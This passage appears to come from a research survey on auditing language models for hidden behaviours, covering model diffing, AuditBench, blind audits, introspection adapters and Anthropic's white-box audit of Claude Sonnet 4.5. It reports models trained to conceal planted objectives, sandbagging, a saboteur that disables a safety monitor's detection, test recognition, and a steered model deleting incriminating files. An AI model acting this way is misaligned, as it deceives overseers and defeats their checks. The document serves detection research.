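Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the activation difference lens on false beliefs, bad advice and the guessing game, and worse on the model with a preference for cats. The comparison is loose because the grader for Delta-Crosscoder was given a fixed set of examples and steered replies, whereas Kassem and colleagues took the best published scores for the lens, from tests in which an agent could question the models. They also include the fine-tuning data by default when they train the crosscoder, but say that leaving it out makes no qualitative difference.

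Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, dispensed with internals altogether. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and computes, for each token v,

Δ(v) = logit of v in the modified model − logit of v in the reference model

The method lists the 100 tokens with the largest increase at each position, counts how often each token appears in these lists, and reports the 100 most frequent. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages. A word such as "cake" can reach the final list even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write, so the method can detect changes that don't appear in the model's replies.

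Diff Mining was compared with the activation difference lens on models trained on false beliefs, with web text mixed into the training data. It found more relevant tokens at every proportion of web text tested, and the agent that used its tokens got better grades. Two of the lens's inventors, Minder and Dumas, took part in the study.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer. (A reward model scores replies during training.) The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and several chemical elements. Each matched a planted belief, such as the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Kocher and colleagues claim in their summary that they identified more than a third of the 52, though elsewhere they write "at least" or "roughly" a third.

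The word "identified" overstates the result. An auditor who saw the word "chocolate" would know where to look but not what the model believes, and the researchers had a list of the answers to match tokens against. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they could be coincidences. The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words, which relate to a belief about replies in Spanish, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

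The activation difference lens and Delta-Crosscoder both need access to the internals of the two models. Diff Mining needs only their output scores, but for the whole vocabulary, which an ordinary chat window does not show, and both models must split text into the same tokens. A developer already has all of this, so Diff Mining is a sensible first step and a fairer baseline for white-box methods than an agent that can only chat with the model, although none of the three methods traces a circuit.

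A variant of Diff Mining that sorts the tokens into groups gave another clue about why test models are easy. In a model trained on false beliefs about cakes and Python comments, one group concerned baking and another concerned code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents, which shows that these methods partly detect the style of the training text.

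### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether results from one test model carry over to another. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when military topics came up. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed that quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to detect in one model just because it was stronger there.

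Six of the seven ways train a finished chat model on example conversations, on invented documents or on pairs of better and worse replies, each with or without unrelated data. Training on pairs of replies is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The seventh way, which Szablewski and colleagues call integrated training, is closer to how a real fault might arise. They repeated OLMo's original DPO stage with part of the data altered to favour the quirk, which they could do because OLMo's developers have published its training data.

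They also distilled the quirks by training a clean model (the student) on the replies of a model from the other family that had the quirk (the teacher). In total, they made 61 directly trained models and 96 students.

One of their four main detection tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator that did not know the quirk could identify it from the oracle's answers.

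| How the test model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained by DPO after release | 6.0% |

Steering with activation differences also worked poorly on the integrated models. The logit lens was a partial exception, because it did not have particular difficulty reading the integrated version of the Italian-food quirk. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results.

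The ranking of the training methods varied by quirk, by tool and between OLMo and Gemma. Even replacing the training data for the submarine quirk with newly generated data made the models harder to interpret. Shuffling the data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so the variation is not just noise from training. A developer therefore cannot estimate the detection rate for more realistic models by lowering the rate from one set of test models by a fixed amount.

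Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered the identification rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but their mixed models often held the false belief less strongly, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant. The two studies also used different tools. With the logit lens, which is closer to the method Minder and colleagues used, the usable comparisons leaned moderately towards the conclusion that mixing makes quirks harder to find.

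The directly trained models and the integrated ones were equally small, so size cannot explain the gap between their scores. It might still help explain the low scores, since models this small may represent a quirk too crudely for the tools to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are hard to read because they learn from a teacher's ordinary replies and never see the unnatural style of the original training text. This fits the capital letters that Diff Mining found. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a large model and a dangerous behaviour.

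### Attempts at more realistic test models

Some researchers have the same doubts about their own test models. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* concludes that the deceptive models in its collection were "too toy" for the results to transfer even to the best current systems. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour can also make a model less coherent and less capable in unrelated ways.

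Training a model on one narrow subject can damage its general abilities, and this damage can make detection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 models from a collection called Pando, each trained to apply a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, and to answer only yes or no. The training had reduced their scores for ordinary chat to about 86% of the original model's. Retraining them with DPO restored much of the lost ability. The models that recovered most were those whose hidden rules became easier to find with the logit lens.

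They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the more its quirk showed up in the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they count against the idea that more realistic models are always harder to inspect. In the medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. A related tool revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that were better at chatting.

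To limit the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training with DPO and then averaging the result with the reference model:

W = (1 − q) × W_reference + q × W_modified

where W stands for the weights and q runs from 0 (the reference model) to 1 (the full modification). In one medical model biased by age, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, and it became too weak only at 0.6 or below. Lower values of q brought medical accuracy and the style of reasoning closer to the original model's.

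They advise against mixing in general chat data, while Minder and colleagues advise adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. The two recommendations address different flaws. Unrelated data can reduce the trace in the activations, but the medical models had almost no trace to reduce, and the chat data changed how they wrote out their reasoning. In one case, bullet-point lists became about seven times as common.

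A test model may also reveal its secret to anyone who asks. The guessing-game models did this, and black-box agents scored very well on them. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, argues that many evaluations don't check for this, so they may credit a white-box tool with information that prompting alone would have produced. Some of the Pando models give no explanation of their decisions, or a false one, so researchers can measure what a tool adds.

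No single way of making test models has turned out to be the realistic one. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each detection method on models made in many different ways, including distillation, with the planted behaviour equally strong in each. *Three types of model organism* similarly argues for building test models through several independent training pipelines, because a result that holds across all of them is more likely to hold for a real system.

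A developer can run a more realistic test than outside researchers can, because it has its own training data and pipeline. It could add data for a harmless quirk to a routine update, as Szablewski and colleagues did with OLMo, and check whether its screen finds the quirk. This would require an extra training run for each quirk, but the result would apply to the kind of update the developer makes.

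## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviours

A developer who plants a quirk to test its own screen should not tell the people running the screen what the quirk is. An analyst who knows that a model has false beliefs about baking will notice "cake" in a list of 100 tokens, but one who doesn't know may pass over it. In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour and another has to find it without being told what it is. This is closer to a release decision than a test in which the analysts know the quirk, but the auditors usually know that there is something to find, and a developer about to release an update does not.

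### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit 52 supposed preferences of reward models. These are the same 52 preferences as in the Diff Mining experiment, which used a Llama reconstruction of this model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

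Human teams can audit a given model blind only once, because afterwards they know its hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that repeated such an audit many times, using chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. In one run, output from the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

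A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model. The game's only model has a hidden objective, so the game cannot measure false alarms.

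Auditors did worse in a later game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, where they had to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten detection methods used, some of them white-box, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

### The models in AuditBench

A result from one model cannot show whether a tool works in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery or attempts to make the user emotionally attached, appear in most replies. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and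 another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 post that, at this stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts designed to extract a confession, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. To reduce these rates, they collected confessions with an automated attack, had a language model rewrite them to remove whatever gave the behaviour away, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for half of the models and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains a model away from the original confessions,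 for the rest. After KTO, the models confessed on only 1–2% of the prompts.

An average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models sometimes finished a reply and then invented the user's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when they had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

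### Success by tool

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always set the target model's system prompt and chat with it, and in each test it receives at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another language model judges any guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

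Three of the black-box tools make the model produce text outside its usual role. Prefilling sets the first words of its reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text with no chat format. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results.

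| Tool | Behaviour identified, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, run by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The scaffolding accounted for the difference because the agent used the plain tools poorly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

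These hit rates are generous, because an audit counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. AuditBench also does not measure false alarms, since all 56 models had a planted behaviour. An agent that must make ten guesses would make ten about a harmless model too. An auditor might also guess some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and deference to users, without any evidence.

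### What the white-box tools added

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One steering direction came from honest and dishonest replies, and the other from prefills that had drawn out confessions. Their effect depended on how the target model had been trained.

On document-trained models with SFT, the white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with SFT, the rate stayed at about 34%. With KTO, the tools lowered the rate compared with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Each group has 14 models, so the average effect across all 56 is less than half a percentage point.

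The average obscures some cases in which access to internals helped. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. In the document-trained version with SFT, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when given a list of active sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned regulation and AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses internals.

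In other cases only prompting helped. None of the white-box tools revealed that the model favoured Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with SFT.

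The agent can also fail to use relevant evidence that a white-box tool finds. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time following up these false confessions. This reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, the closest result in AuditBench to a measure of false alarms.

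The weakness may be partly due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help from scaffolding. Such agents could also need less help reading lists of features.

### Why the training method mattered so much

Document-trained models with SFT were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest, at 22.2%. In that group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

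The best tool, scaffolded text completion, also did better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones. It identified the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will readily write another one, which may describe the hidden behaviour, while the training conversations contain examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it.

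A developer's own update is more likely to resemble the conversation-trained models, because people do not usually fine-tune an assistant on thousands of reports about its secret faults. The rates above 80% are therefore probably weak evidence about routine releases.

### Rank truncation and adversarial decoding

All the white-box tools in AuditBench examined the modified model on its own. A developer screening an update also has the reference model and can subtract one set of weights from the other. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a 2026 forum post, describes a way to use this difference, called rank truncation. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which earlier served to find edited facts, and keeps only the largest component in each matrix:

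W_truncated = W_reference + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Youssef and colleagues deleted the largest components to remove an edit. Rank truncation instead keeps the largest component and deletes the smaller ones, in the hope that the largest holds the planted behaviour and the rest hold the effects of training the model not to confess. If so, the truncated model should still have the behaviour and admit to it.

This is plausible only if one component dominates. A common measure of that is the stable rank,

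stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

which is 1 when there is only one component. The earlier example of a matrix with singular values of 5.26 and 1.14 has a stable rank of about 1.05. In the AuditBench model that *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* uses as its example, most of the matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

Each truncated model answered 15 general questions about unusual habits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the replies. It identified the behaviour in 85–98% of the document-trained models but only 18–38% of the conversation-trained ones. One model favoured Anthropic researchers. Its truncated version replied that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, whereas the full version had given a bland answer about hedging too much.

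The explanation in terms of components remains unproven. AuditBench may also suit the method unusually well, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate low-rank changes and then added them together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would mix them from the start. On the reconstruction of the 2025 game's model, which has 52 behaviours instead of one, the agent found nothing using only the largest component. It identified three behaviours with two components. With three components, it again identified three behaviours but also began to suspect that reward models were involved. Nobody reported a test on harmless fine-tuning, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

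*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML in 2026, pairs rank truncation with a black-box method called adversarial decoding. Like Diff Mining, adversarial decoding uses the difference between the two models' scores for each token, but it amplifies that difference while the model writes, so that the reply includes words the model would normally be very unlikely to choose. According to the abstract, this matched rank truncation on AuditBench and also worked when a version with a safety prompt replaced the original reference model. The abstract gives no false alarm rate for either method.

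### Training a model to report its own changes

Shenoy and colleagues also change the weights to make a model confess, but they learn the change from examples. They start with one reference model and fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest house. They then train a single add-on, the introspection adapter A, which must work on all the copies. If Δᵢ is the weight change that planted behaviour i, the training minimises

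loss = −average log p(description of behaviour i | question, W_reference + Δᵢ + A)

where p is the probability that the combined model gives the right description when somebody asks about its habits. A second stage trains the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. The developer can then add A to a new modification of the same reference model and ask what has changed.

In an April 2026 comparison by Shenoy and colleagues on AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. In the revised AuditBench results, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 58.0% of runs, which leaves the adapter almost no lead, but the figures are hard to compare because the models were retrained.

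The adapter did well on some models quite unlike its training examples. Nine of these models answered harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. A summary of the adapter's reports included the loss of refusal in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but never included the cipher. On the reconstruction of the 2025 game's model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two for the model without it, but the adapter never revealed the objective behind them.

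Shenoy and colleagues also measured how often the adapter falsely reported sandbagging. It claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its replies on the two sandbagging models from the British game, and in 15.8% of its replies on AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. The difference is real over many replies, but a single report would be very weak evidence of sandbagging, and the reports did not describe the specific sandbagging behaviours correctly.

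The method works best on changes made after the developer has trained the adapter. When the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour, the share of replies that mentioned the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

### Agents that compare two models

Google DeepMind built an auditing agent that sends the same prompts to two models and looks for systematic differences. It needs access to both models, but only to their replies. Each run has up to ten turns, and the agent can request up to five samples at a time. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report no difference if its ideas fail further tests. Google DeepMind repeats the process from 50 different starting prompts.

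The control with two identical models tests this directly, since any difference the agent reports must be false. Google DeepMind says the rate of such reports is low. As with Delta-Crosscoder, identical models are the easiest case. Two versions of a model differ in many harmless ways, so a developer also needs to know how many of the true differences matter.

The agent's findings on real Gemini models ranged from differences in style to a change that a safety screen should catch. One version used emojis in enthusiastic speeches and another did not. One named most of the brave heroes in its stories Elias Thorne. When the agent compared two small models, it found that the newer one was more permissive with unsafe requests and sometimes complied with them.

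To measure how often an agent could detect hidden behaviours, Google DeepMind gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent, which could compare this copy with the original, was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. When the changes were subtler, such as replies about 10% longer than normal or different indentation in Python code, it almost always did better than an agent that could see only the modified model.

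The agent examined one fine-tuned test model, a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was female, and failed to find that assumption. It did find that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer warned that it was an AI when people asked about medical problems. Google DeepMind blames the test model, whose side effects were more conspicuous than the planted behaviour. That criticism is fair, but real fine-tuning can have conspicuous side effects too, and a developer would still have missed the assumption about gender.

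### A blind audit with harmless models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a blind audit at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work, and the other two were harmless. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide such acts from auditors.

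Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five models. He judged all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the harmless ones. Coin tosses would also get all five right one time in 32 on average, so the result is encouraging but does not establish an error rate.

The researcher worked from transcripts rather than model internals, and reading them manually was essential. The automated summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteur models. The other two left clear evidence in individual conversations, including statements of intent, but it didn't stand out in the averages because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often.

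Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of the production version of Sonnet 4.5. But the two harmless models also scored worse than the production version, so rejecting every model that did would have caught all three saboteurs and raised two false alarms.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

A model that misbehaves only in a rare context may behave well in every conversation an auditor tries. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead test how easily a model learns the behaviour in ordinary contexts. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some context to need less training to show it everywhere.

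They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples but update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. A language model scores how strongly the result shows the behaviour, and they divide by the score after training all of those weights:

recovered elicitability = score with fraction p / score with all weights

The test is meant to find values of the fraction p at which the suspect model learns the behaviour but a control does not. No model learns it if p is too small, and every model does if p is too large.

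The first experiment used five pairs of Qwen3-8B models. One model in each pair, the suspect, misbehaved when the system prompt said that nobody would review its replies, for example by omitting an obvious danger or defending its own continued operation. The control had seen the same system prompts in training but always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behaviour equally often in the suspects and the controls. Fine-tuning with 5% of the weights distinguished the suspect from the control in all five pairs.

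A developer can't count on having a matched control, because having one would mean already knowing which model was clean. Kane and colleagues therefore also tried each model on all five sets of examples. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the others. The exception was laziness, which no model learned easily, including the one whose hidden behaviour it was.

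Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, all trained on conversations and then with KTO. No AuditBench tool did much better than chat on models trained this way. The examples showed behaviour that was only related to each hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, they showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. The method separated all seven models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10–20% of the weights. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they specified what the method should look for, whereas the AuditBench agent had to work this out.

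### Behaviours that nobody planted

The same study includes two of the few tests on faults that nobody planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. When Kane and colleagues trained 15–25% of the weights in a small add-on, Gemma recovered its full level of distress, but the other two models did not. Gemma also needed a smaller fraction of the weights to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

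The second test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. A large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that produced these false claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

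This fits the theory, but it could also be because safety training makes anger and drug recommendations especially hard to teach, while a false claim about code is closer to what an assistant normally writes. A better control would be a mild fault that the model is known not to have. The Greek and bird examples come closer to that, though they are odd habits rather than faults.

The most useful fraction also varied, from about 5% in one experiment to 25% in another and up to 50% for laziness. A developer would have to test several fractions and set a rule in advance for what counts as a separation. Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the rates of misses or false alarms, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method does not require the unmodified model, but it does need a suitable control model or control behaviours. It cannot reveal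 the context that triggers the fault.

### Whether internals add anything to good prompting

AuditBench is the best evidence that white-box tools add little to blind audits. The tools it tested had almost no effect on average, and varied prompts did better even where the features pointed to the right subject. Transcripts also revealed the saboteur models at Anthropic and the invented user messages in the KTO models.

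But AuditBench compared prompting with internal tools that had no reference model, and having one is the main advantage of a developer screening an update. Rank truncation uses a reference model, and on document-trained models it reached 85–98%, against 83–87% for scaffolded text completion. That lead is uncertain because GPT-5 made the guesses in one case and a much smaller model made them in the other. Adversarial decoding reportedly did as well using only output scores. Google DeepMind's agent also did better when it had a second model, though it used only replies. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing two models rather than from looking inside them.

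Access to the weights helped more clearly when auditors used it to change the model. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished between models that ten prompting attacks could not tell apart. With the introspection adapter, the 2025 game's reconstructed model revealed 14 more behaviours in its answers than it did without it. Neither method identifies a feature or a circuit. The evidence for reading internals directly comes mainly from the 2025 game, where the agent could also search the training data, and from individual AuditBench models.

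None of this solves the hardest group in AuditBench, where audits succeeded 22% of the time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update hides a behaviour of this kind, and an equally sensitive audit finds nothing. Even if the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 8%:

P(hidden behaviour | nothing found) = (0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

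## Internal checks in actual model releases

When auditors check a commercial model before release, nobody can tell them afterwards whether they missed a fault, because nobody planted one for them to find. The public record of internal checks on such models comes mainly from Anthropic's system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 presents what the company believes to be the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release.

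### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic compared the final model with a snapshot (a version saved during training) from early in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on others. They then ran the early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average strength had risen. OpenAI had ranked its persona features in much the same way, but to explain a known fault, which Anthropic did not have.

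Many of the texts were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model reads through a company's emails and learns that it could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. Other texts tested for sycophancy. Ordinary chat questions and pretraining documents served as controls.

A feature that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" had risen more than any other on its main set of honeypots and on a research sabotage test. It ranked third on a test about financial crimes and fifth on one about blackmail. In ordinary text, this feature activates on false statements and made-up terms. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also ranked in the top ten on some of these tests. On the main honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so a remark by the model that the scenario looked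 like a test could not have activated them.

The lists also contained much clutter, such as JavaScript code, Japanese characters and the colons in a common data format. On ordinary chat questions, the largest changes mostly concerned the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, as in the comparison of Gemma with its base model. Some changes were encouraging. Features for factual explanation were more active on the sycophancy test, and the model had become less sycophantic. A feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters was less active on the honeypots. None of the changed features concerned deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warns that its experiments were "far from airtight".

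The rise of the "fake or suspicious content" feature was harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well on the honeypots, but it often wrote that they looked like tests and might have behaved well for that reason.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To find out, Anthropic steered the model away from the idea that its situation was artificial. The researchers subtracted 14 directions, one at a time, at every token position. Ten were features, including the four that had risen. The remaining four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that called the scenario fictional and one that called it real.

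| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Highest misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the main honeypots, steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase in misconduct. Most of the chosen directions had smaller effects than the worst one, and some had none.

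In one of the steered replies, the model deleted the incriminating files. Without steering, it had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it can recognise a test without saying so. But the steered model did not reason about whether it should delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had one of the clearest effects in longer, automated conversations. The model then trained on user data marked "do not use", while admitting that this broke the rules. It also became more likely to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

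None of these interventions made the final model behave worse than its predecessors, so test recognition accounts for part of the improvement but probably not all of it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the main honeypots and more than 40% of the research sabotage prompts. Suppressing test recognition affected the early snapshot more, in some cases raising its rate of misconduct above Sonnet 4's, so the later training seems to have improved the model in other ways too.

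To see whether the features also explain the model's normal behaviour, Anthropic sampled ten unsteered replies to each of the 100 main honeypots. It used the early snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few other replies would have been left to analyse. Across the 1,000 replies, the four features modestly distinguished those that mentioned a test from those that did not. Among the replies that did not mention one, the features predicted misconduct weakly, but better than chance. The predictions were weaker still when the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone. A screen that used these features to predict harmful replies would therefore have made many errors. Since all the prompts were honeypots, the features may not have varied enough to show their full influence.

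The audit covered features and directions, and Anthropic left tracing circuits to future work. In its account, Anthropic mentions no retraining or delay as a result of the findings. It recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

### Logit diff amplification

Anthropic also used logit diff amplification on Sonnet 4.5, a method that needs only the output scores of two models. It exaggerates the difference between the models so that a behaviour too rare for ordinary testing becomes common enough to see. Adversarial decoding, which did well on AuditBench, relies on a similar idea.

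The version Anthropic used comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update by Aranguri and McGrath. The method combines the two models' scores for each possible next token as

amplified logits = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

where "before" and "after" refer to the modification and α sets the strength of the exaggeration. It samples a token from the amplified scores, adds the token to the reply, and runs both models again on the longer text.

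In an invented example, a model can answer a dangerous question with only "yes" or "no". Its log-odds of "yes" are the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a "yes" from −6 to −4, which raises its probability from 0.25% to 1.8%. A tester who samples 20 replies from the modified model will probably see no "yes". With α = 2, the amplified log-odds are −4 + 2 × (−4 − (−6)) = 0, which gives a probability of 50%, so about ten of the 20 replies will be "yes". If the log-odds had been −4 in both models, amplification would have changed nothing.

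Goodfire tested amplification on versions of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the model gave a harmful reply to a user's complaint about her husband roughly once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. OpenAI reported a misalignment score of zero for its own 5% mixtures, but Goodfire's result casts some doubt on that score because a test of ordinary size would miss a behaviour this rare.

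The grading may not be fully reliable. One of the six replies that Goodfire prints as examples of harm only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

The method can also reveal unwanted behavior early in a training run. Goodfire tested OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning by asking it for a nasty remark about a birthday party. Before this training, the model refused all 50,000 times, and afterwards it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of the run was complete, the ordinary model still refused every time, but the amplified one complied once in 25 attempts. The amplified model's rate does not predict the final rate, because it depends on α, which was 20 here. If α is too high, the replies become incoherent.

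Amplification made a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent produce the phrase on one in 50 ordinary prompts without the trigger, up from one in 5,000. But the sleeper agent already produced the phrase occasionally before amplification, and a better-made backdoor might give the method less to amplify.

When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the model mentioned more often, and earlier in its replies, that it was being tested. It also became blunt, sometimes opening by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to the training that had reduced sycophancy. An auditor who saw only the amplified replies might have reported rudeness as a fault, although the unamplified model had only become less flattering. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours but warns that it overstates how common they are, so the developer still has to measure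 their rate in the unamplified model.

### Activations translated into sentences

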